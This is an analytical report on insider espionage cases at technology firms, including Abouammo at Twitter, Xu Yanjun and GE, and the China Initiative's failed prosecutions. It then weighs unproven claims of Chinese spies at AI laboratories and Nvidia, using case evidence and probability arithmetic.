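| December 2014 | Gave him a luxury watch in London, where they discussed the Twitter account @mujtahidd | Opened the account's private details about a week later |
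| 17 January 2015 | E-mailed him a dossier on the account, "as we discussed in london" | |
| February 2015 | Wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account | Looked up the account's phone number and e-mail address; had recently opened the bank account in his father's name |
| March 2015 | Answered his message with a thumbs-up | Wrote "proactive and reactively we will delete evil my brother" |
| July 2015 | Wired another $100,000 and apologised for the delay | Had left Twitter in May, but asked "Need anything from Twitter?" |
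| Early 2016 | Wired a third $100,000 | Was running a social media consultancy |

The anonymous author of @mujtahidd had a large following and accused the Saudi royal family of corruption. An internal Twitter tool displayed the e-mail address, phone number and IP address for any account. The logs recorded Abouammo opening @mujtahidd on seven days in about ten weeks. He also looked up the e-mail address for a second account, which Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official.

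Abouammo introduced the adviser to a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen and an engineer who could see more user data than Abouammo. Alzabarah met the adviser in Washington on 14 May 2015. A week later he opened @mujtahidd, and kept returning to it until at least September. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Twitter had received a warning in late 2015 that Saudi operatives were grooming Alzabarah. The company questioned him that December, and the next day he and his family left for Saudi Arabia, where he took a job at the prince's foundation. A grand jury later indicted Alzabarah and Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media company, but Abouammo stood trial alone.

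A rule that kept foreign nationals away from user data would have stopped Alzabarah, who had the wider access, but not the citizen who introduced him to the adviser. Two people are far too few to estimate how well nationality predicts risk, but the case shows that a firm can miss state agents if it looks only at foreign staff.

### What persuaded the jury

FBI agents visited Abouammo at home in Seattle in October 2018. He told them the watch was "plasticky and cheap" and worth about $500, although he had tried to sell it for $42,000. He said the adviser had repeatedly asked him to look at @mujtahidd and that he had done so, but he denied passing on any private information. He described $100,000 from the adviser as payment for consulting after he left Twitter. When the agents asked for proof, he went upstairs and e-mailed them an invoice about half an hour later. Its metadata showed he had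 created it while they waited.

Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between Abouammo and the adviser. The trial judge, Edward Chen, acknowledged that there was "no direct evidence" that Abouammo had handed over what he looked up, but thought the circumstantial evidence was substantial. The defence argued that checking accounts was part of Abouammo's job, that the tool displayed private details whether he wanted them or not, and that nobody had proved an agreement.

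In August 2022 the jury convicted Abouammo of acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, one count of fraud, two counts of money laundering and falsifying a record. It acquitted him on five other fraud counts. Chen sentenced him to 42 months in prison, below the advisory range of 70 to 87.

Prosecutors had relied on a 2021 ruling in the case of Bijan Rafiekian, whom they accused of working for Turkey. The appeals court wrote that "savvy operatives cover their tracks", so a jury may infer direction without e-mails from an official or bank records leading to a government. The rule is reasonable, but a jury can still infer direction wrongly. Rafiekian won a new trial, and prosecutors dropped his case in 2023.

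### Does an adviser count as an official?

Abouammo argued on appeal that the adviser held no public office. The adviser ran a youth centre and the prince's personal foundation, which UNESCO recognises as a non-governmental organisation. Prosecutors had called an expert who testified that power in Saudi Arabia comes from closeness to the rulers. They also had the adviser's application for a diplomatic visa to accompany the king to Camp David in May 2015. The application described him as a "foreign official/employee" and listed his employer as "Royal Court".

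The Ninth Circuit upheld Abouammo's conviction in December 2024. Section 951 covers direction by a foreign government or by an official, so the adviser's title did not matter as long as he "was acting for the Kingdom, and Abouammo knew this". The judges added that the visa application would have been enough to show that the adviser was an official even under Abouammo's narrower definition.

This reading makes it harder for a government to hide behind a foundation or a consultancy. Abouammo's lawyers warned that it could also let prosecutors treat anyone with "proximity to power" as an official. In countries where most rich people know the ruling family, that could include many business contacts. The main protection against this is that the jury had to find that Abouammo knew he was acting for a foreign government or official. There was good evidence that he knew, since he had told colleagues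 he was working with "His Majesty's team".

The appeals court asked only whether a rational jury could have convicted, the same test Judge Chhabria applied when he acquitted Ding of espionage. Timing helps explain the different results. Ding's known dealings with state bodies came after the thefts in his indictment, whereas the adviser raised @mujtahidd with Abouammo before the lookups began.

### What the Supreme Court decided

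The U.S. Supreme Court considered only where prosecutors could try Abouammo for the false invoice. He created it in Seattle, but the trial was in San Francisco, where the investigating agents worked. In *Abouammo v. United States*, decided on 11 June 2026, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous court that a trial for falsifying a document must take place where the defendant falsified it. The court reversed the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back.

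The foreign-agent conviction was not part of that question, so the decision neither weakens nor strengthens the finding that Abouammo acted for Saudi Arabia. Kagan wrote in her summary of the facts that he gave a Saudi official confidential information, but this was background to a dispute about location, and the justices did not review the evidence for it. The Ninth Circuit had already set aside his 42-month sentence in 2024 and ordered Chen to sentence him again.

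### Xu Yanjun and the invitation to Nanjing

The defendant in the Xu Yanjun case was the handler. Xu, a Chinese citizen, joined the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, in 2003 and became a deputy division director in Jiangsu province. His job was to obtain foreign aviation technology, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Xu* (2024).

Between 2013 and 2018 Xu and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign aerospace companies to give talks in China, and paid their travel costs and a fee. Local specialists told Xu beforehand what technology they wanted, met the visitors, and afterwards judged how useful their information was and what to ask next. Xu used the name Qu Hui and posed as a director of a provincial science association. He generally chose people with connections to China, a category that includes many American citizens.

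In March 2017 a man who said he ran the international office of a university in Nanjing contacted a GE Aviation engineer through LinkedIn. The engineer specialised in composite fan blades and had no part in the case of Xiaoqing Zheng, who designed turbine seals for GE. The engineer agreed to give a talk while visiting his family in China that May. He told his hosts that he couldn't share GE's proprietary information, but he didn't tell GE about the invitation, and before leaving he copied five export-controlled training documents to his own computer without permission. After the talk he received $3,500, which he understood came from Xu.

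The FBI interviewed the engineer in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. He wrote to his Chinese contacts on the FBI's instructions and offered to take part in another exchange, then said GE was sending him to Europe instead. Xu asked him to copy the files on his work computer to a portable drive and bring the computer with him. Xu said some files the engineer had already provided contained "pretty good stuff". He suggested meeting in a coffee shop in Belgium, where other GE employees would be less likely to see them.

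Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague in April 2018 at the FBI's request. Xu was carrying blank memory cards, a card reader, an empty hard drive and envelopes containing $7,000. The two men had four phones. Someone wiped one of them remotely soon after the arrest, but the others contained messages and documents about Xu's intelligence work. Agents also recovered photographs of the engineer and his family, and a picture of a handwritten note with a diagram and detailed questions about GE's fan blades.

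Prosecutors charged Xu with conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets. Section 951 would have been a poor fit because it covers acts inside the United States, and Xu had worked from China and Europe. A jury convicted him on all four counts in November 2021, and a year later the judge sentenced him to 20 years. On appeal, Xu argued that the conspiracy counts combined separate schemes, that a former CIA officer's testimony about spying methods had improperly addressed Xu's own intentions, and that the sentence was too long. The Sixth Circuit rejected all three arguments in July 2024 and reached the same result in an amended opinion that August, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*.

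President Biden granted Xu clemency on 22 November 2024 as part of a diplomatic exchange for three Americans imprisoned by China, but no court has overturned the verdict. The headline of Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich (2024), *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*, is inaccurate, because the article says that one of the three released Chinese nationals faced a child pornography charge. China said that at least three of the people it got back had been held for "political purposes" (Fortune, 2024).

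The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* names Ji Chaoqun as another of the three. He was a Chinese student in Chicago who later enlisted in the US Army Reserve. In 2022 a jury convicted him under section 951 of working for Xu's service, and he was sentenced to eight years in prison. At Xu's request, he had bought background reports on engineers and scientists whom the service might recruit. Anyone could buy these reports, and buying them was a crime only because he did it for the service.

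### Admissions in the technology industry

Ping Li, a naturalised US citizen in Florida, pleaded guilty in August 2024 to conspiring to act as an agent of China. He had worked for a major American telecoms company and then for an IT company. Li admitted that Ministry of State Security officers had asked him for particular items over several years, including one of his employer's training plans, which he uploaded to an online account he shared with them. He received four years in prison. Such an admission is much stronger evidence of state direction than an inference from payment dates, although a defendant who pleads guilty also benefits from accepting the government's account.

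Two prominent cases from 2025 had clear links to a state, but neither charge required proof of direction:

- Peter Williams, an Australian who managed a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in October to stealing trade secrets. He had sold hacking tools to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer. The plea shows that he sold the tools, and the advertising makes state benefit likely, but he did not admit that Russian officials had asked for them.
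- Christina Chapman, an American in Arizona, received eight and a half years in July for helping North Korean workers pose as Americans and take remote IT jobs at more than 300 US companies. Prosecutors described a scheme that earned money for the North Korean government. The crimes she admitted were fraud, identity theft and money laundering.

### Which evidence a firm could find alone

The Twitter and Xu cases contain the same broad types of evidence, in very different strengths.

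| Type of evidence | Twitter case | Xu case | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named handler | An adviser whose visa application gave his employer as the royal court | An intelligence officer using a false name | A firm may learn the name; a government can usually establish the employer |
| Tasking messages | The dossier on @mujtahidd; the WhatsApp messages were lost | The request for the work computer, and the note about fan blades | A firm, if the messages are on its own systems; otherwise a government |
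| Payment timed to delivery | $100,000 in the same month as several lookups | $3,500 after the talk, and $7,000 in cash at the planned meeting | A government, through bank records or an arrest |
| A cover story | Consulting fees, backed by an invoice made on the spot | A university talk and a science association | A firm can notice undeclared travel or work; a government can test the story |
| Cooperation or an intercept | An interview in which Abouammo made partial admissions | An engineer who wrote to Xu under FBI guidance, and seized phones | A government |

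Identifying an alleged handler is weak evidence of state direction on its own, because an employee may know that person for ordinary reasons. Abouammo's job required him to deal with prominent Saudis, and many engineers know someone in a ministry at home. Prosecutors have described contacts between Abdulrahman Alfozan and Saudi officials but have not publicly produced a message asking him for information. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

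A tasking message is much stronger evidence because it links the official to the act. The dossier identified the account that Abouammo was looking up and referred to an earlier conversation about it. But it did not show whether the adviser wanted private details or only wanted Twitter to act on a complaint, which was a legitimate request to make of a liaison manager. Xu's requests left little room for an innocent explanation because they included copying a visiting speaker's work laptop to a spare drive.

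Evidence of payment is most useful when the amount and date fit a delivery of information and nothing else explains the money. The first $100,000 reached Abouammo while he worked at Twitter, which undercut his claim that the adviser paid him only for later consulting. The two later payments are more ambiguous because he had a consultancy by then. In Xu's case, the fee for the talk was unremarkable and became suspicious only because of later events.

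A recruiter's false cover story is good evidence that the recruiter has something to hide, but it can help the employee. Section 951 requires a person to know that a government is involved, and someone who believed in the science association did not know. Abouammo's invented invoice showed that he himself was hiding something. Someone concealing bribes from a private person might have invented the same invoice, so it supported the other evidence of state direction but couldn't replace it.

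Twitter had logs of the lookups, a rule against gifts worth more than $100, and managers who knew which accounts Abouammo had reason to open. With those it could have dismissed him for misusing private data, but it had no way to obtain the Lebanese bank records or the visa application, which prosecutors used to connect the lookups to Saudi Arabia. Such evidence also depends on the firm keeping logs. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's security chief from 2020 to 2022, alleged in a complaint to US agencies that the company did not record what engineers did in its live systems.

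A firm can also damage the case by confronting an employee before it calls the FBI. Within a day of Twitter questioning him, Alzabarah was out of investigators' reach, and they lost whatever he could have told them about the adviser's instructions. The FBI approached the GE engineer quietly and could promise him that he would not face charges if he helped. It then let Xu spend months writing down what he wanted. An employer cannot offer immunity from prosecution or arrange an arrest in Belgium, so the best a firm can usually do is preserve its records and call the FBI before it confronts anyone.

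## How often have such suspicions proved wrong, and at what cost?

A firm that reports a suspicion to the FBI adds to several thousand open counterintelligence cases, most of which apparently never lead to a criminal charge. The bureau does not publish how many are mistaken. Court records give a partial answer for people who are charged. Between 1996 and 2020, prosecutors failed to prove theft or any comparable crime against nearly one in five defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act.

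### What the FBI's figures count

Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said in July 2020 that the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case about every 10 hours. Almost half of its nearly 5,000 active counterintelligence cases concerned China, and more than 1,000 involved stolen technology, according to the transcript, *The Threat Posed by the Chinese Government and the Chinese Communist Party* (Mead and Wray, 2020).

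The total then hardly changed. Defense One's *FBI Opens a Case on Chinese Activity ‘Every 10 Hours’* (2021) reported that senators heard in April 2021 of more than 2,000 investigations. ClearanceJobs' *The Chinese Threat Is Real* (2022) reported that Wray again spoke of more than 2,000 in January 2022, with a new one every 12 hours. In October 2023 he still put the number at about 2,000.

At one new case every 10 to 12 hours, the FBI would open 730 to 876 a year. If it kept up that pace from July 2020 to October 2023, it opened roughly 2,400 to 2,800 cases, and it must have closed at least as many, since the number of open cases did not grow. Prosecutors charged far fewer people. MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants in the first three years of the China Initiative, the Justice Department's programme on China-related crime.

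An open case therefore does not confirm that someone is a spy. FBI agents may start a preliminary investigation on any allegation that points to a possible crime or threat to national security, so Maria's account of a colleague photographing a screen could be enough. A full investigation needs specific facts that reasonably indicate a crime or threat. Even then, the case may centre on someone a foreign service is trying to recruit. Other cases concern hackers who have never left China, or front companies.

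A case that closes without charges is not necessarily a mistake. Agents may have warned the suspect, the government may have expelled them, or they may have gone home.

Newer figures are harder to use. In July 2026 the FBI director, Kash Patel, announced that the bureau had arrested 113 "active foreign spies" and that counterintelligence arrests had risen by 53%, but he gave no reporting period, baseline or method, according to IBTimes UK's *US Facing New Threat Wave?*. La Opinión's *FBI asegura haber neutralizado a 113 presuntos espías extranjeros* (2026) reported that an FBI video put the number of alleged Chinese spies expelled in 2026 at 62, an increase of 933%. That implies an earlier figure of six, but the bureau didn't explain what period the six covered.

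Three months later, five people familiar with the matter told NPR that the effort was shrinking and that many field offices had filled only 50% to 60% of their counterintelligence posts because the bureau's leaders had put immigration and violent crime first (*As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind*, 2026). The FBI called this false and said its counterintelligence task forces had grown to more than 1,500 people. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that she would rather know how many people the government had expelled and how many networks it had exposed. Arrests can rise simply because agents stop watching suspects sooner.

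### Four attempts to count outcomes

Researchers have had to build their own lists to study how cases end. Andrew Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, studied a random sample of Economic Espionage Act cases in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018) and extended the work with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021). MIT Technology Review published its database of China Initiative cases in December 2021. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has compiled a list of reported Chinese espionage incidents.

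| Source | What it covers | Size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's 2018 study | A random sample of Economic Espionage Act cases, 1997–2015 | 136 cases, 187 defendants | Charges under other laws |
| Kim's 2021 study | All available Economic Espionage Act cases, 1996–2020 | 190 cases, 276 defendants | Charges under other laws |
| MIT Technology Review | China Initiative cases, 2018–2021 | 77 cases, 148 defendants | Cases outside the programme |
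| CSIS | Reported Chinese espionage against the United States, 2000 to early 2023 | 224 incidents | Companies' lawsuits, most smuggling cases, other countries' spying |

None of the four can include spies who were never caught, so they are of little use for estimating how many AI engineers work for a state. They are better evidence of what happens to people after an accusation.

Court files rarely record race, so Kim used defendants' names as a proxy. He counted defendants as possibly innocent if a court acquitted them, if prosecutors dropped every charge, or if their only conviction was for something like lying to investigators. This group included 11% of defendants with Western names, 26% of those with Asian names, and about a third of those with Asian names whom he took to be US citizens. His 2018 study had also found that Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent.

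The gap between 11% and 26% is probably too large to be chance, but the cause is debatable. Prosecutors may bring weaker cases against people with Asian names. Cases that reach into China may also be harder to prove, because the witnesses and records are there. Two results fit the second explanation poorly. Defendants with other Asian names, such as Indian ones, fared much like those with Chinese names, though there were only 25 of them. The rate was also higher for citizens than for foreign nationals, whose cases presumably involve more evidence abroad.

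The 2021 study refers to people who were "falsely accused", but acknowledges that a failure to convict does not prove innocence. It also found that defendants with Chinese names received an average of 27 months in prison, compared with 12 for those with Western names. Kim could not adjust for the value of what each group stole.

One of his findings is relevant to bail disputes like Abdulrahman Alfozan's. Judges refused bail to 8.2% of defendants of Chinese descent and 1.6% of those with Western names. Only one of the 249 people released on bail fled, but judges had presumably kept some of those most likely to flee in custody, so the figure may understate the risk.

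Kim's method measures whether prosecutors proved a crime, not whether they proved a link to a state. It would count Linwei Ding's case as a success for the prosecution even though he was acquitted on the espionage counts. Only 31 of the 276 defendants were charged with espionage. Prosecutors alleged that 46% of the 276 had stolen for someone in China and 42% for an American person or business.

In MIT Technology Review's database of China Initiative cases, 40 of the 148 defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial by late 2021, and many of the others were abroad and out of reach. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The initiative's focus changed over time, and 16 of the 31 cases that prosecutors announced in 2020 concerned "research integrity", mostly scientists' failure to declare Chinese posts or grants. Nineteen cases involved scientists suspected of belonging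 to the Thousand Talents programme. Fourteen of those rested on failures to disclose, and prosecutors did not allege a transfer of intellectual property to China in any of the 14.

The Justice Department never defined the programme, so the reporters had to judge for themselves which cases belonged in the database. On 19 November 2021, shortly after they sent questions, the department removed at least 20 cases from its online list and added about four, according to *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* by APA Justice, an Asian American advocacy group. MIT, which owns the magazine, was then paying for one defendant's lawyers, but the magazine is editorially independent and readers can check its counts against court records.

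CSIS's list of Chinese espionage is a poor guide to how often accusations fail, because failed ones stay on it. It still includes four Chinese researchers charged with visa fraud in July 2020, though prosecutors dropped the charges a year later. An entry for 2011 presents an attempted theft by the Pangang Group as fact, though prosecutors have since abandoned that case. One intrusion at NASA appears in the same words under both April 2005 and April 2006. CSIS describes the list as incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like".

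The think tank also concludes that nationality predicts espionage while ethnicity does not, and that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruits. Its list can't establish the first point because it includes no Chinese nationals who did nothing wrong. Kim's data allow a rough comparison. About 46 of his defendants were Chinese nationals, fewer than two a year, while Wray put arrivals of Chinese students and researchers at more than 100,000 a year. Even if prosecutors caught only one thief in a hundred, there would be fewer than 200 new thieves a year. The rate could be higher at an AI laboratory, which has more worth stealing.

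### Xi, Hu and Chen

FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, the chair of Temple University's physics department, at gunpoint in May 2015, and prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. They said he had e-mailed Chinese colleagues the design of a "pocket heater", an American company's device for making superconducting films, despite promising to keep it confidential. The e-mails were about different technology. Physicists, including one of the heater's inventors, explained this to prosecutors, who dropped the case that September.

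The accusation against Xi rested entirely on a technical misreading that a specialist could have caught before the arrest. An agent comparing a laboratory's secret training code with published methods could make the same kind of mistake. In 2023 a federal appeals court let part of Xi's lawsuit against the government proceed. Kim's datasets exclude his case because he was charged with wire fraud, so counts of Economic Espionage Act cases miss some failed prosecutions as well as some spies.

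Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, taught nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. He was the first academic to stand trial under the China Initiative, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. The FBI began by looking for a spy, and agents watched him and his son for nearly two years. Prosecutors then charged him with defrauding NASA, which US law restricts from funding joint work with China, by hiding a post at a Beijing university.

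At the trial, an FBI agent admitted to wrongly telling the university that Hu had ties to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu without a second trial. He found no evidence that Hu had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for.

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT and a US citizen, was arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of concealing Chinese affiliations when he applied for an Energy Department grant, and the US attorney in Boston suggested that he was loyal to China. Colleagues said he had been doing ordinary academic work, nearly 200 people signed a letter of support within days, and MIT paid for his defence, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, after Energy Department officials told them that the form had not required Chen to disclose those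 affiliations.

Prosecutors didn't accuse any of the three of espionage in court. They charged Hu over paperwork after a spy inquiry had found nothing.

### Why the China Initiative ended

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prioritise trade-secret theft. According to the list of goals published by the USC US-China Institute, it also planned a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as researchers whom a foreign government had co-opted into transferring technology. This extended the programme to universities, which usually publish their research. Only 3% of the cases in Kim's 2021 study involved secrets from academic or government research institutions.

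ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative* says that by November 2020 the government had conceded in a report that the Department of Justice had won convictions in only three cases involving academics, none for economic espionage. Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney who helped lead the initiative, said there were many disclosure cases because espionage takes longer to investigate.

Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the programme in February 2022. He said that grouping cases under one country's name had encouraged a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He didn't find that prosecutors had acted out of bias. The department returned to emphasising economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to ASEE Prism (2022), an engineering-education magazine. By then the programme's name was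 causing prosecutors problems in court, and in two cases they had tried to bar any mention of it.

Some members of Congress want the programme back. The House of Representatives voted in September 2024 to create a similar "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not take up the bill. In July 2025 the House Appropriations Committee called for the original programme's return in a non-binding report on the Justice Department's budget. Prosecutors can bring such cases without the programme, and they charged Ding two years after it closed.

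### The effect on other scientists

Hu spent more than a year under house arrest and lost his job, which the university restored after his acquittal. Many other scientists lost their jobs without being charged. According to a Science article cited in Kim's 2021 study, 54 had lost their jobs by June 2020, after the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, began asking universities about grant-holders' foreign ties.

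The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues measured the wider fear in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 61% had thought about leaving the country.
- 45% of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them.

An advocacy group helped distribute the survey, and worried people were probably more likely to answer it, so these percentages may be too high for Chinese-American scientists as a whole. Respondents who have thought about leaving also may not leave.

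Xie's group used the addresses on published papers to track actual moves. More than 1,400 scientists of Chinese descent switched from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, 22% more than the year before. A later analysis found that departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because Chinese universities were offering better posts and the pandemic disrupted travel and visas. Losses among leading AI researchers look smaller, since most of those Sheehan and Zhuang traced had stayed.

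Ruixue Jia and colleagues found stronger evidence of harm to research in a 2024 study of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the National Institutes of Health began its inquiries in 2018, scientists with past collaborators in China became less productive than those with past collaborators in other foreign countries. Because both groups had collaborators abroad, general difficulties with international research are unlikely to explain the difference.

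These studies covered academics. Employees of AI firms may react differently, since few depend on federal grants but some have visas tied to their employer.

Fear of being suspected can also damage security. In his 2020 speech, Wray praised an American who reported a suspicious offer of "consulting" work from a Chinese intelligence officer posing as a headhunter. An engineer born in China who receives the same offer may well keep quiet if news reports have led him to expect that the FBI will treat him as the suspect.

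### The argument that prosecutors catch too few

Officials who see the secret cases say the public ones are a small sample. Commenting on two indictments in 2018, The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) put the real number of cases in the "hundreds, if not thousands". Darren Tromblay's ITIF report, *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), calls insiders the most damaging channel for Chinese economic espionage. Many thefts never reach a court because firms stay silent, suspects leave the country or agencies refuse to reveal a source.

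Some proven cases are serious. Wray cited Hongjin Tan, who stole trade secrets worth more than $1 billion from an Oklahoma petroleum company, and Shan Shi, who stole the technology for a foam used in submarines. Both had applied to the Thousand Talents programme.

In October 2023 the heads of the five domestic security services in the Five Eyes partnership appeared together in public for the first time, at a Hoover Institution event (2023). Mike Burgess, the Australian chief, called the Chinese government's theft of intellectual property unprecedented in human history. Wray said that China was "keenly interested in stealing our AI". The five services' agreement carries some weight, but less than five independent judgments would, because they share intelligence.

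David Vigneault, then head of Canada's intelligence service, said that China had passed legislation to force "any person of Chinese origin anywhere in the world" to support its intelligence services. This overstated the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which refers to Chinese organisations and citizens. It does not cover a Canadian whose parents emigrated from Shanghai, although Chinese officials may still pressure relatives. When officials blur citizenship and ancestry in this way, they encourage employers and investigators to suspect people on the wrong grounds.

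In 2023, CBS News illustrated the harm from trade-secret theft with a wind-turbine technology company that laid off nearly 700 workers after a Chinese firm stole its secrets. The details match the case of American Superconductor and its customer Sinovel, which a US jury convicted of the theft in 2018. Sinovel had recruited a Serbian engineer at the American company's Austrian subsidiary, so screening Chinese staff would not have found him.

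Supporters of tougher enforcement also point out that a collapsed case does not show that the accused was innocent. A judge may exclude the decisive evidence, a witness may refuse to travel, or prosecutors may drop a case to protect an informant. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators are 70% sure a suspect is guilty when they charge him, and that the case would collapse 15% of the time if he were guilty and 60% if he were innocent. A collapse would then lower the probability of his guilt from 70% to about 37%.

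The reason a case collapses can matter more than the collapse itself. Prosecutors dropped the case against Xi because the accusation was false. Chen had no duty to make the disclosures at the centre of his case, and the court acquitted Hu on the question of intent. Sometimes, as with Pangang, prosecutors drop a case without giving a reason. A defendant in that position can't clear his name at trial, and a firm deciding whether to hire him later has no verdict to rely on.

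## Why can outsiders seldom confirm or refute a claim?

Xiaoxing Xi could show that the accusation against him was false because prosecutors had charged him and physicists could read the e-mails. Most claims about spies at AI companies never reach a court, so outsiders cannot examine the evidence. Two such claims drew wide attention in autumn 2026. A former researcher said he was almost certain that China had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, and unnamed officials told reporters that Chinese intelligence had recruited a woman close to the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

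### Coxon's "90%"

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and publicly accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI that can improve itself. That autumn he told the podcast host Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies at both firms. When Bet-David asked how sure he was, Coxon said "90%", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

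According to Antena 3, citing the South China Morning Post, he was arguing more broadly that a longer American lead in the AI race would be worth little because China could steal the results whenever it liked.

Coxon offered no evidence, as UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* pointed out. Infobae reported that he said colleagues talked about the subject at work, sometimes as a joke, but staff would probably joke about spies even if there were none. He refused to name a suspect, and when Bet-David brought up an Asian-American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not consider the executive a spy. He rejected stereotyping Chinese people, said he did not want a "witch hunt", and acknowledged that he was not an expert in security procedures.

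One of Coxon's claims, that the AI companies do not run background checks on their employees, can be compared with other reporting. It fits poorly with the Financial Times report that OpenAI had tightened its checks on staff and applicants by 2024, and with Anthropic's recent hiring of counter-intelligence staff. NDTV's version, that the laboratories do little vetting, is easier to defend.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, wrote on social media that the claim seemed really irresponsible. The coverage partly supports his criticism. Both Antena 3 and UDN followed the claim with MacroPolo's 38% figure for researchers of Chinese origin, and many readers will have connected the two despite Coxon's warning. The news accounts quote no response from OpenAI or Anthropic, but neither company could have said much, because no firm can show that it has no spies and confirming a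 suspicion would alert the suspect.

### What a 90% chance requires

Suppose that a firm has 5,000 employees and that each has the same small probability, p, of being an agent, independently of the others. The chance that none of them is an agent is (1 − p)^5000. For a 90% chance of at least one agent, that figure has to equal 0.1:

p = 1 − 0.1^(1/5000) ≈ 0.00046, or about 1 person in 2,170

| Chance of at least one agent among 5,000 staff | Rate it requires | Average number of agents | Chance that a randomly chosen employee is innocent |
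|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 7,200 | 0.7 | 99.986% |
| 90% | 1 in 2,170 | 2.3 | 99.954% |
| 99% | 1 in 1,090 | 4.6 | 99.908% |

Raising the probability from 50% to near certainty takes about four more agents in a firm of 5,000. No screening method can measure a rate that finely, so Coxon would have needed very good information to know that the right figure was 90% rather than 50%.

The answer also depends on the firm's size. If 1 employee in 2,170 were an agent, a start-up with 500 employees would have only a 21% chance of employing one. Coxon was talking about two firms at once. If each had 5,000 staff and they were infiltrated independently, a 90% chance that both had an agent would require about 1 employee in 1,680 to be one. If a country that got into one firm would nearly always get into the other, the required rate would be close to 1 in 2,170.

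Agents are not spread evenly, because an intelligence service wants people with access. If all the agents were among 1,000 employees who could see valuable material, about 1 in 435 of that group would be an agent, and more than 99.7% would still be innocent. If they were all among 2,000 foreign nationals, the rate would be about 1 in 870. Agents might also recruit their friends, which would put several in some firms and none in others. A 90% chance that a firm has at least one agent would then imply a higher average number of agents per firm.

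Coxon could therefore be right about both companies without giving anyone a reason to suspect a particular colleague. His claim is also more likely to be true if "spy" includes people who don't know whom they are helping, such as an engineer who writes reports for a fake consultancy.

A claim that Chinese intelligence has agents at AI firms would be very hard to disprove. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that prosecutors have a 5% chance each year of publicly charging an agent at a firm that has one. Someone who was 90% sure that a firm had an agent should still be about 89.5% sure after a year without a charge, and about 84% sure after ten. Only something like full access to Chinese intelligence files would refute the claim, though a single conviction could confirm it for one firm.

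### The Nvidia allegations

Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that AI companies use, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied for years against limits on selling them to China. On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials suspected a Chinese businesswoman close to Huang of gathering information for Beijing, according to *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026). Reuters could not verify the allegation. The businesswoman had run a Singapore-based data-centre company that US agents had been investigating over suspected chip smuggling. Prosecutors had charged nobody by mid-November, Chakraborty (2026) reported in The Indian Express.

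Much of the reporting concerns a classified memo of 30 March 2026, which drew on a CIA report. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, oversaw the drafting. Reporters have described it in several ways:

- US agencies believed that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited the woman, according to The Tribune's *Smear campaign against China* (2026), which cited The New York Times.
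- The ministry had recruited her, "potentially as an asset", in the words of a Reuters report in Business Standard's *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*.
- The memo did not definitively call her a spy with orders to collect intelligence on Huang, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried.

According to NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?*, a person familiar with the memo told The Washington Post that Rubio had stated the CIA's findings more assertively than the agency had. Outsiders can't compare the memo with the CIA report because both are classified.

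Reuters' sources said the agencies agreed on the underlying facts but not on what they meant. The FBI assessed that the intelligence did not show her to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. The CIA thought it did not clearly show that she held sensitive national security information or passed it to China, but acknowledged that new evidence might emerge. Other officials saw her contact with the ministry as a sign of cooperation. NDTV Profit's *Is The Spy Narrative Falling Apart?*, citing CNN, quoted Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying the Justice Department had reached "no conclusions" about her.

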